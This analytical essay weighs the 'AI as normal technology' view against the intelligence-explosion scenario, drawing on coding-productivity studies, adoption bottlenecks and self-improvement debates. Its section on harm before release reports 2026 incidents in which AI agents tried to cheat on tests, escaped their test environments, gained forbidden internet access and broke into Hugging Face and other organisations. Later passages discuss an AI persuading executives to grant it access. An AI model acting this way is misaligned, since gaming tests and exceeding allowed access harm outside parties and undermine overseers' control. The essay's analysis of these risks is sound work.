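In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company set several hundred engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review, and the company merges it into the main code once someone approves it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The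 company did not limit spending on AI tools, and the paper treats the company's results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. Some of that rise may have come from changes that affected everyone, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months as a control. In simplified form, their preferred model is:

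log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + 0.11 × (1 if using AI, otherwise 0) + 0.025 × log(1 + lines AI has written for that developer so far)

At the level of use in April 2026, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, which means about 46% more pull requests (*e*^0.38 ≈ 1.46). Only about 12% comes from starting to use AI, and the rest builds up with use. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people take time to learn a tool. But productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster, so some of the link may come from productivity increasing AI use.

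The size of the gain is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted estimate an average effect of roughly 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised a developer's output by 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This difference may help explain why, in an earlier trial, experienced open-source developers working on mature projects were 19% slower with AI.

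Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Reviewers commented on only 21%, down from 39%. Developers did not later have to reverse a larger share of changes, which is reassuring about sudden failures but not about code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

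### From code to finished software

More work remains between a merged pull request and software that people use, so Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at several stages, up to the release of a finished version. They combined GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's private data on who used its AI tools, and matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because apparent non-adopters in the same year may have been using AI privately. The table gives the average increase in a developer's weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

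| Kind of tool | Lines of code | Files changed | Commits (saved changes) | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Agents working on their own | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | Not measured |

Adding the rows gives about 180% more commits and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a "weak-link" model, in which people at each stage have to do something with what the previous stage produced. Let *θ* be the weight of the previous stage's output and *σ* a measure of how easily more of that output can replace human effort. When *σ* is below 1, unlimited output from one stage multiplies the next stage's output by only

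(1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

The autocomplete results fit best with *θ* at about 0.75 and *σ* at about 0.25. At these values, even an infinite supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59% if people did everything else as before. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and treat the numbers as suggestive.

This bottleneck may not be permanent, however, because AI could take over more stages of software development. Agents working alongside developers increased the number of files changed by 187%, far more than the model allows for a tool that only writes lines of code. Demirer and colleagues infer from this that the agents also help with later stages, and they expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of those stages.

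People also have to adopt software once it's built. Developers released about 100,000 new iPhone apps in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before releases accelerated in 2025. New releases also rose in the Google Play and Chrome stores but changed little on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. On all four platforms, the new apps attracted no more total use in their first three months than earlier apps had. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them. These figures exclude software that companies build for their own staff, so they could miss much of the benefit.

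### Why programmers still have jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe software engineering as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, executing the plan and delivering something engineers can answer for. AI has shrunk the middle layer, but people still have to understand users' needs and take responsibility for the product. Studies from before coding agents estimated that developers spent anywhere from 9% to 61% of their time coding. If coding became instant and everything else took as long as before, a developer could finish between 1.1 and 2.6 times as much work.

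Narayanan and Kapoor cite Demirer and colleagues for an eightfold increase in code and 30% more releases, but these figures are for different sets of tools. Agents working alongside developers produced about eight times as much code and 20% more releases. All the tools together produced about 17 times as much code and 30% more releases. Both correct pairs show a bigger gap between the growth in code and the growth in releases, which slightly strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's point.

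Narayanan and Kapoor have fairly strong evidence that AI has caused few layoffs. Snap cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026, but an activist investor had been demanding savings, and 150 of the jobs were in its augmented-reality division, where AI was an unlikely cause. In March 2025, New York began asking companies that file legally required notices of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. More than 160 companies filed in the first year, and none said yes. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had, and it accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 laid-off workers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that companies might under-report automation as a reason.

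But Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, because firms can simply hire fewer people. They cite Federal Reserve economists who find that employment of American coders is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that lasted ten years, there would be roughly a quarter fewer of these jobs than otherwise. Slower hiring most hurts people trying to enter the profession. The estimate leaves out self-employment, so some of the missing coders may have started businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper software to create so much demand that companies may employ more engineers.

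The evidence so far supports the "hasn't" in their title much better than the "won't". They argue that firms will keep people accountable for what they deliver, and they regard poorly supervised agents as rare enough to make the news. Yet at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and late in the study the company began approving some automatically. This required only that the company accept less human checking, not that AI become able to take responsibility, and the company's main measure of success gave it no reason to stop.

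### Which speed matters?

People who disagree about how fast AI is spreading are often talking about different things. Everyone can get access to a model on the day a company releases it. How often people use it, how much of their work they do with it, how much more they produce, and whether anyone benefits can each change at a different speed.

The AI Futures Project doubts that time spent using a product is a good measure of its importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It suggests looking at what users will pay, which is growing unusually quickly. But customers' spending, which is the AI companies' revenue, can grow much faster than the work customers get done. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer,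 while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The extra $800 a month may still be a bargain compared with an engineer's salary.

National averages are good evidence on whether the whole economy is changing quickly, and so far they support Narayanan and Kapoor. They are much weaker evidence about the AI Futures Project's scenario, which depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. Most of these surveys cover private firms, and there are far too few AI companies to affect the averages.

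## Do barriers to adoption slow the AI companies themselves?

The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an intelligence explosion needs only a few organisations to adopt AI, above all the companies that make it. An AI company could use its models to build better models while hospitals and courts carried on much as before. Their caution would matter only once someone offered them the resulting AI, which by then might be far more capable than anything they had prepared for.

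### A few eager adopters

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the adopters that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. Only the AI companies have to adopt AI for the intelligence explosion to start. The government and the military affect how much power the AI systems gain afterwards, because the government could regulate or stop the companies and the military could put AI in charge of weapons.

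AI companies face little regulation, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and they can use a new model before releasing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that perhaps the most significant thing about advanced AI is that "we can use it to do faster AI research". The AI Futures Project doubts that fear of mistakes will hold such companies back. In July 2025, after an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. Its makers took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

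On government adoption, the AI Futures Project relies on its survey of how often public employees use AI and on the suspicion that AI was used to calculate the April 2025 tariffs. It sees a possible feedback loop in which AI influences the rules governments write for AI. Both are weak evidence for such a loop, because the survey counts an employee who drafts emails with a chatbot every day as a frequent user, and nobody has established who calculated the tariffs.

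The evidence on the military is even weaker. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, about a year before the scenario had expected such contracts, in late 2026. But the sum is roughly a thousandth of the department's annual budget, and the AI Futures Project infers only that the military plans to use AI "for something". The evidence on the AI companies is much stronger, and it is the only part that the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on.

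### Friction inside the AI companies

Companies that are skilled with AI and eager to use it can still face delays. The software company that He and colleagues studied faced no regulatory barriers, yet AI raised its developers' output by only an estimated half, because human review limited further gains.

Anthropic seems to have gained more. In November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in a year as they used to in two, mostly because of AI assistance (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). METR attached substantial uncertainty to the estimate, and Anthropic, which had commissioned it, redacted the most useful evidence.

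Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even at the AI companies. In a September 2026 note, he argued that people can hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, but they will still have to do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to write down. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people chances to notice what AI is doing and correct it.

The bottleneck is therefore partly a choice. The software company let a growing share of its code through without human review, and an AI company in a race could do the same with its research. Narayanan thinks human control could break down under "full RSI", meaning closed-loop self-improvement, and that this loop is a better target for regulation than how much computing power a company uses.

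Accidents also slow AI companies. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs. One part of the training stopped for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks is very short compared with the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take elsewhere, but it would be about 4% of a year-long takeoff.

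Together, these obstacles might slow an AI company by weeks or months. The normal-technology view's case for a delay of decades depends on a further claim, that powerful AI has to learn from the world outside the company.

### What a laboratory can't teach

Steve Newman states that claim most clearly in *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts essay that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft. He contrasts the claim with *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Such a company could miss problems that laboratory tests are unlikely to look for. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, once crowded into a parking lot and began honking at one another in the middle of the night.

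AI companies have started to seek experience with the problems of particular industries. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the farm-machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about applying pesticides. A model that writes code well may still handle farmers' problems badly if it has never been used on them. Even if the model handled them perfectly, the company would need a product that farmers could use and permission from pesticide regulators.

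Newman also gives the likely reply, which is that AI can practise writing software inside a laboratory. A system that became superhuman at it might also learn to plan and manage long projects, and those abilities could help it advance quickly in other fields without much feedback from them. Defenders of the normal-technology view can resist this reply only by arguing that AI can't go far beyond people even in software, or that skill in software doesn't carry over to other fields. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that some of it carries over to attacking computer systems, but that field is close to software, so they are weak evidence about farming, medicine or politics.

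### A better model and a drug trial

Suppose that an AI company secretly has a model far better at biology than any other, and the model designs a promising drug. Let *R* be the years of research that AI can speed up, *s* the factor by which it does so, and *W* the years that the company must spend on trials and approval. If these come one after the other, the whole project takes

*T* = *R*/*s* + *W*.

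If *R* is four years and *W* is six (both invented figures), a model that does the research ten times faster cuts the total from 10 years to 6.4. An infinitely fast model cuts it only to 6.

The model could also help by choosing better drugs. A company that tests candidates one after another needs ten trials on average to find a success if one candidate in ten works, but only two if one in two works. But a rich company can test many candidates at once, so better choices would mainly save it money and spare patients useless treatments.

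*W* can also change. In 2020 governments authorised the first Covid vaccines within about a year of the virus's discovery, although the makers still had to give them to tens of thousands of volunteers and wait to see who fell ill. The company could run its trials in a country with looser rules. A superintelligent system might also help its owners reduce bureaucratic delays, as the AI Futures Project expects, though it couldn't make a slow side effect appear sooner.

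So the trial delays the cure, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but not the company's AI research, because the company tests new training methods on computers rather than patients. On the timetable of *AI 2027*, the whole takeoff would be over while the drug was still in trials. The company would face a wait like *W* in its AI research only if it ran short of something physical, such as chips or electricity, and had to build a factory or a power station to get more. The AI Futures Project admits that AI faces more barriers in industry, where using it may mean building robots and refitting factories.

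The example therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the benefits of AI and the AI Futures Project's view of the order of events. Very capable systems could exist well before slow institutions make much use of them.

### Harm before release

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that order of events without much alarm, because they write in their guide that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". On this view, a very capable model would be harmless while it stayed in the laboratory. Several incidents in 2026 cast doubt on this premise.

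In July, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems, agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat on the test, and the break-in did not improve their scores. They obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they had also reached other outside systems.

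Anthropic was affected too. On 30 July it disclosed that its models, including an internal one, had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's agents also probed American government sites over the summer, including a Medicare portal. The Associated Press reported that by late September OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

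If deployment means releasing a product, these incidents refute the premise. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to have customers. The earlier models involved were no closer to release, since OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs in May.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that testing a model is a way of using it. OpenAI had run these agents on real computers inside its own network, with weaker safeguards than its commercial products have. If deployment includes making AI available to a company's own staff, then OpenAI had deployed the agents, and that deployment caused the harm.

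With older kinds of AI, development and deployment were easy to tell apart. Epic could train its sepsis tool by running calculations on old medical records, and the tool couldn't hurt a patient until a hospital installed it. Companies now train agents by having them carry out tasks on computers, so training is already a kind of use. If an agent gets out of its training environment, it can affect people outside the company.

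The broad reading of deployment keeps the premise true but removes most of the reassurance that Narayanan and Kapoor draw from it. They are reassured by the long delay between a new capability and its effects, which leaves many chances to intervene. If a training run counts as deployment, that delay can be very short, and it can begin before anyone outside the company knows that the model exists. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, thinks the break-in exposed a "huge blind spot" in AI policy.

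### Whose failure was it?

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says very basic engineering practices would have prevented it. She thinks talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls the break-in a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that complex, tightly connected systems are bound to produce eventually. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that it had failed at alignment (giving the agents the right goals) as much as at security.

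Khlaaf's explanation best fits the normal-technology view, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary precautions to contain capable systems. She is also right that OpenAI has an interest in how people describe what happened. But even if OpenAI could have prevented the harm with stronger barriers, the risk still arose before release.

Outsiders can check only part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public depends largely on OpenAI for information about what happened in May and June.

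Even by OpenAI's own account, the company was slow to understand what its agents were doing. One of its teams noticed in late May that agents were gaining forbidden access to the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realize how much the agents had been doing. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

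An AI company can be among the world's quickest adopters of AI and still be slow to adapt to it. OpenAI could put a new model to work at once, but it took much longer to learn what the model was doing and adjust its precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of organisational slowness, and in this case it added to the danger.

The incidents don't show that an intelligence explosion has begun or is near. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better test result, not to improve themselves, and the known damage was modest.

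### What an attacker can skip

In their answer to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that human attackers needn't wait for organisations to adopt AI. The same must be true of an agent that escapes from a test, because nobody at Hugging Face had decided to adopt it.

This is in tension with Narayanan's claim in his interview with Persuasion that many bottlenecks lie between AI's capabilities and its effects, "both good and bad". He adds that this applies especially to people who want to build AI into the economy and get something useful out of it. That qualification matters because harmful uses can face fewer bottlenecks. A break-in has to succeed only once to do harm, but a new drug helps nobody unless it is safe, wins approval, goes into production and doctors prescribe it.

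Causing physical harm takes more than access to a model. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone planning a biological attack would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that is hard to learn from a text. A thief who stole the biology model in the earlier example to make a poison would face the same obstacles, but wouldn't have to spend six years on trials and approval.

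## Why do its authors doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence?

Narayanan and Kapoor make three claims about self-improving AI, which people on both sides often run together:

- AI that can take over AI research is still far off.
- If it arrived, progress in AI methods would still run into limits.
- Even unlimited progress in methods would not give an AI system overwhelming power.

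A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Narayanan and Kapoor rest most of their case on the claim about power. They say in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that their argument holds even if AI methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". Evidence that AI research is accelerating therefore doesn't refute that argument, although it does remove one reason not to worry about self-improvement.

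### Is self-improvement far off?

Their view of recursive self-improvement has changed. In April 2025 they pointed out that AI development already relied heavily on AI and expected automation to keep increasing gradually. That September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They had found more unsolved research problems than they expected, and suspected AI researchers were unusually bad at finding new paradigms. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called self-improvement achievable in the laboratory and asked his audience to suppose that a company managed it within a year.

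The shift is smaller than it looks, because by then he had separated modest self-improvement from the ambitious kind that replaces a whole research community. He thinks AI could soon make itself much faster and more efficient, since a computer can measure both. He doubts it could make itself much more creative, since nobody knows how to test creativity properly. He suggests that people working on a hard problem gradually improve how they represent it in their minds, so they can sleep on it and come back better equipped. Today's AI systems can't do this. He presents the idea as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

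Others think the gap will close very soon. Salvaggio reports that in November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "a couple of months away". According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Patel thinks AI research is similar to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. He thinks both fields contain many easy gains for anyone persistent enough to look for them.

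Salvaggio objects that companies train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Mathematics has plenty of these. An AI experiment also produces a score, but the score doesn't measure whether the experiment was worth running. Anthropic seems to see the same remaining gap. According to the summary of its essay on the subject in *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), current systems are far along in carrying out research but still held back in choosing which problems matter.

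Narayanan's group found similar weaknesses when it gave agents unpublished research questions, but he sensibly doesn't rely on that result, because developers might soon overcome the weaknesses. The "far off" claim is now the least secure of the three.

### From delegating a task to an intelligence explosion

In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated its research, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was coming. Narayanan replied with a one-line chain of six things he thinks people confuse, but didn't define them. To illustrate them, suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new way of filtering training data produces a better model.

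1. Task delegation: the researcher asks an AI agent to write the filter and run the comparison, then checks and repairs its work.
2. Task automation: the agent does the whole job without supervision. This seems to be what Anthropic means by its fifth level of automation, which stood at 0% in the chart.
3. Process automation: AI also does the work between tasks, such as suspecting the data in the first place, judging whether a small improvement is real, and deciding when to give up.
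4. Faster progress: the company's models improve sooner than they otherwise would. Ten times as many experiments might not achieve this if most of them test small variations on one idea.
5. Recursive self-improvement: the improved model is better at finding the next improvement. A filter that makes a model better at answering medical questions may do nothing for its research.
6. Intelligence explosion: each gain arrives faster than the last. A loop could instead bring smaller gains each time and fade out. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that today's loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

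Narayanan is right that none of these steps guarantees the next. He points out that people made the same mistake about software. In 2025, many expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and companies would drop their software suppliers and build everything themselves. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they ship software only moderately faster.

But the chain doesn't include how likely each step is, and the steps needn't come in order. Only two months after the chart with no fully automated tasks, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress had doubled, mostly through AI assistance. If METR is right, AI sped up progress at Anthropic while people were still doing the work between tasks, so a human bottleneck doesn't rule out a large acceleration. Narayanan could reply that benchmark scores are a poor measure of progress, and he has a broader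 argument about science to support this.

### Why more research may not bring faster progress

The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress has kept up, because AI researchers tend to work on whatever is already popular. For decades the field neglected neural networks, the basis of nearly all AI today. Now it has spent most of a decade on one design, the transformer, despite its well-known limitations.

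They see a more general pattern behind this herding. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. A scientist in a small field might read most of what appears and notice a strange but promising paper. In a huge field, she can't read most of it, so she uses the famous papers as a guide, and authors who depart from those papers risk having no readers. The most cited papers therefore keep their position for longer.

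Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, an essay of July 2025, extend the argument to science as a whole. They describe a "production-progress paradox": the rate at which scientists publish papers rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by every measure they could find, stayed constant or slowed. They draw on several kinds of evidence:

- Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although far more people and money had gone into research by then.
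- In 1970, 90% of the papers behind that year's Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old. By 2015 the share was 50%. Either great discoveries have become rarer or committees take longer to recognise them.
- Nicholas Bloom and other economists found that it takes ever more researchers to keep up the same rate of improvement in computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy.
- Disruptive papers, which later researchers cite without citing the work that came before, make up a shrinking share of the total. This is the weakest evidence, since citation habits change, and the measure doesn't count the protein-folding program AlphaFold as disruptive.

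Narayanan and Kapoor consider it very clear that science yields less progress per researcher and per dollar than it used to. They are less sure whether total progress has slowed.

They expect AI to widen the gap between the number of papers published and the progress science makes. AI makes papers easier to write, so each reader will miss more of them, and researchers who consult the same few models may end up with the same ideas. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a study of over 2,000 college admissions essays, in which each extra essay by a person added more new ideas to the pool than each extra essay by AI. Admissions essays are very different from machine learning research. A 2026 Nature paper by Hao and colleagues, listed in The Biologist's *AI won’t fix a broken system*, is more relevant. According to its title, AI tools "expand scientists’ impact but contract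 science’s focus".

Some of these obstacles may matter less inside an AI company. Copies of a model can read every paper in the field, and they don't need publications to get a job. The company can also test an unfashionable idea by training a small model, without waiting for other scientists to accept it. Sameness is a more serious danger. Ten thousand copies of one model might propose much the same hundred experiments, in which case they would be equivalent to far fewer researchers than the company expected.

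One reader of *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a forum copy of the essay, objected that the AI leaders it responds to were talking about future systems very different from the language models of July 2025. That objection is fair, although the problem of many researchers sharing one mind could well persist with better models.

A lot also depends on why science has slowed. The most common explanation is that scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor find this unconvincing, because people have wrongly declared fields finished before, as with physics in the 1890s, and because new tools keep opening up new fields. They put more weight on how universities reward researchers. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who are also sceptical of an intelligence explosion, disagree with them. In work summarised by Noahpinion, they conclude that new ideas in AI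 research probably are getting harder to find.

This disagreement among the sceptics affects how lasting the obstacle to self-improvement would be. If bad incentives slow science down, which is the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, a company could avoid the problem by organising its AI researchers better, for example by assigning some of them to unpopular ideas. Better organisation wouldn't fix a shortage of easy discoveries, so that shortage, which they find unconvincing as an explanation, would be the more lasting obstacle.

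### A gradual rise can be steep

The AI Futures Project accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the speed of AI research. It agrees that AI research, like everything else, could suffer from conformity, and that automation will increase gradually. But it uses a comparison with Mount Everest to argue that gradual automation need not be slow.

Suppose AI capability, on some agreed measure, doubles in 12 months, then in six, then in three, and so on. The first five doublings take about 23 months, and the last three take just over five. The curve has no jumps, but a government that needs six months to pass an emergency law would have time to react only to the first two doublings. Growth can also be alarming without becoming infinite in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a class of growth that outpaces any exponential but stays finite at every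 point in time.

So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that automation will have no single decisive moment, but their readers still wouldn't know how much time they had. Readers can't work this out from the herding argument either. It gives a good reason to think that a company could waste much of its AI labour, but a company that wasted nine tenths of a vast supply might still move faster than it does today.

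### From intelligence to power

People who warn about superintelligence often draw a scale of intelligence with animals at the bottom, humans above them and AI eventually far above humans. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone to place them on a single scale. They also think the comparison should be of power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence, because power is what matters for society.

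Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans have become far more powerful with little biological change. People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so when it improves, the people using it become more capable too. They think the fair comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI, and they see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI alone could surpass people using it.

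Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. Like safety researchers who expect superintelligence, they worry that greater capability could bring AI greater power, which could lead to a loss of control. Those researchers generally doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they try to ensure that it will use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI from gaining that power.

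An AI system that redesigns itself might become much better at solving problems, but the redesign wouldn't give it a licence to practise medicine, a factory or a bank account. The guide states that the external bottlenecks to building and using powerful AI "cannot be overcome by improving their technical design". Some limits are natural. In 2026, Narayanan gave the example of the weather, which no computer could predict precisely a year ahead because tiny errors grow until they overwhelm the forecast. He believes that a surprising number of tasks have similar limits and that people are already close to them.

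Chess shows the problem with comparing AI to people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a player helped by a chess program can hardly do better than copy its moves. The pair is as strong as the program only because the person has stopped contributing. If much more work came to resemble chess, people with AI would still nominally match AI but would make fewer and fewer of the decisions. They would also need the AI to act in their interest, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not acting in the interest of anyone there.

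Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most real work is unlike chess because it seldom depends on very fast calculation. When it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts with narrow tools, and people stay in charge of the whole system. That describes current practice well, but companies might not keep people in charge if doing so cost them money, as the earlier example of unreviewed code suggests.

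Technical improvement could also overcome some external bottlenecks if it made AI systems more persuasive. An AI system can't give itself a bank account, but it might talk an executive into giving it one. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise how important persuasion is, and say that control becomes much more manageable "if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern".

### Super-sized machines

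The AI Futures Project answers the claim that superintelligence is incoherent with a parody, Garfinkel and colleagues' 2017 paper *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*. The paper applies the usual arguments against superintelligence to physical size, concluding that no machine could be larger than a human. Garfinkel and colleagues ask whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if size means weight. They also argue that a person and a train together are larger than the train alone.

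The AI Futures Project thinks some beings are clearly more intelligent than others, just as a jumbo jet is larger than a human. It may be pointless to argue about whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both.

The parody works against the argument that people can't compare things without a single agreed scale, but it works less well against the argument about power. A jumbo jet is far larger than its pilot and still goes where the pilot steers it. The person on the train is in a similar position if she can drive it. Narayanan and Kapoor could drop the word "incoherent" and lose very little, because their case depends on who controls the AI, not on whether anyone can rank its intelligence. The AI Futures Project itself isn't sure how much this point matters.

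### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor base two predictions on their view of human abilities. They say AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They say the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In both areas, they think skilled people already do nearly as well as anyone could and that chance accounts for most of the remaining error.

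The AI Futures Project sees no reason to treat the best human performance as the limit. In 1980, someone might have thought professional pundits were as good as human forecasters could get. Researchers have since identified "superforecasters", who do better, and found ways of combining many forecasts that do better still. The project compares Narayanan and Kapoor to someone who learns that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concludes that this must be the speed of light. But it concedes that forecasting was a good example for them to pick, because there may not be much room for improvement.

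In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better polls can improve forecasts, and that they never claimed accuracy had a fixed limit. They claim only that forecasting, unlike chess, gives no decisive advantage to whoever has the most computing power.

A common measure of forecasting, the Brier score, makes the disagreement more precise. It is the square of the difference between the probability that a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance, given the available information, is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

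*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Skill can reduce only the part of a forecaster's expected error that comes from misjudging the chance of an event. If the chance is 70% and a team says 60%, its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.22. Of that, 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event, which even a perfect forecaster can't remove, and 0.01 comes from the team's misjudgment. If good teams usually come that close, AI could improve on their scores only very slightly by thinking harder.

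An AI system could still gain by knowing more. If it read every local newspaper in a country, it might have grounds to put the chance at 90%, which would lower the first term to 0.09. Narayanan and Kapoor allow the human team "simple automated tools", but they don't say whether the team may use the same AI to read the same newspapers. If it may, their prediction becomes very hard to refute.

Forecasting tournaments that AI systems enter are the obvious test of the prediction. But a high place in one would count against it only if the AI beat trained forecasters, preferably a team with tools, and not just the average entrant. The questions would also have to be about geopolitics, not a mixture that includes share prices or temperatures, and there would have to be a lot of them. In the example above, the perfect forecaster leads by only 0.01 a question on average, and luck would hide a lead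 that small until the two had answered more than 300 unrelated questions. Geopolitical questions are often related, since one war can decide dozens of them, so a real tournament would need even more.

The prediction about persuasion is also hard to test, because it covers only persuading people to act against their own interest. Suppose AI raised twice as much money for charity as professional canvassers did. The canvassers would count as trained humans and the lead would be large, but the result would contradict the prediction only if donating was against the donors' own interest.

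Such a result would still not meet the prediction's exact terms, because giving to charity isn't plainly against the giver's interest. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor criticised a study that measured persuasion partly by whether people gave a £20 bonus to charity, arguing that people often donate voluntarily. A fairer test might have AI and human experts try to talk participants into a plainly worse bet with their own money.

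But a lead like that over the canvassers would undermine the reasoning behind the prediction. If professional persuaders are near the limit of what anyone can do, AI should not be able to raise twice as much as they do. Narayanan and Kapoor could argue instead that the limit applies only when people stand to lose something, since they may then be much harder to persuade. That might be true, but it would offer little protection against an AI system seeking power. Such a system would only need to persuade an executive that giving it more access was good for business, which might be true for a while.

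## Under what conditions would automated AI research keep accelerating?

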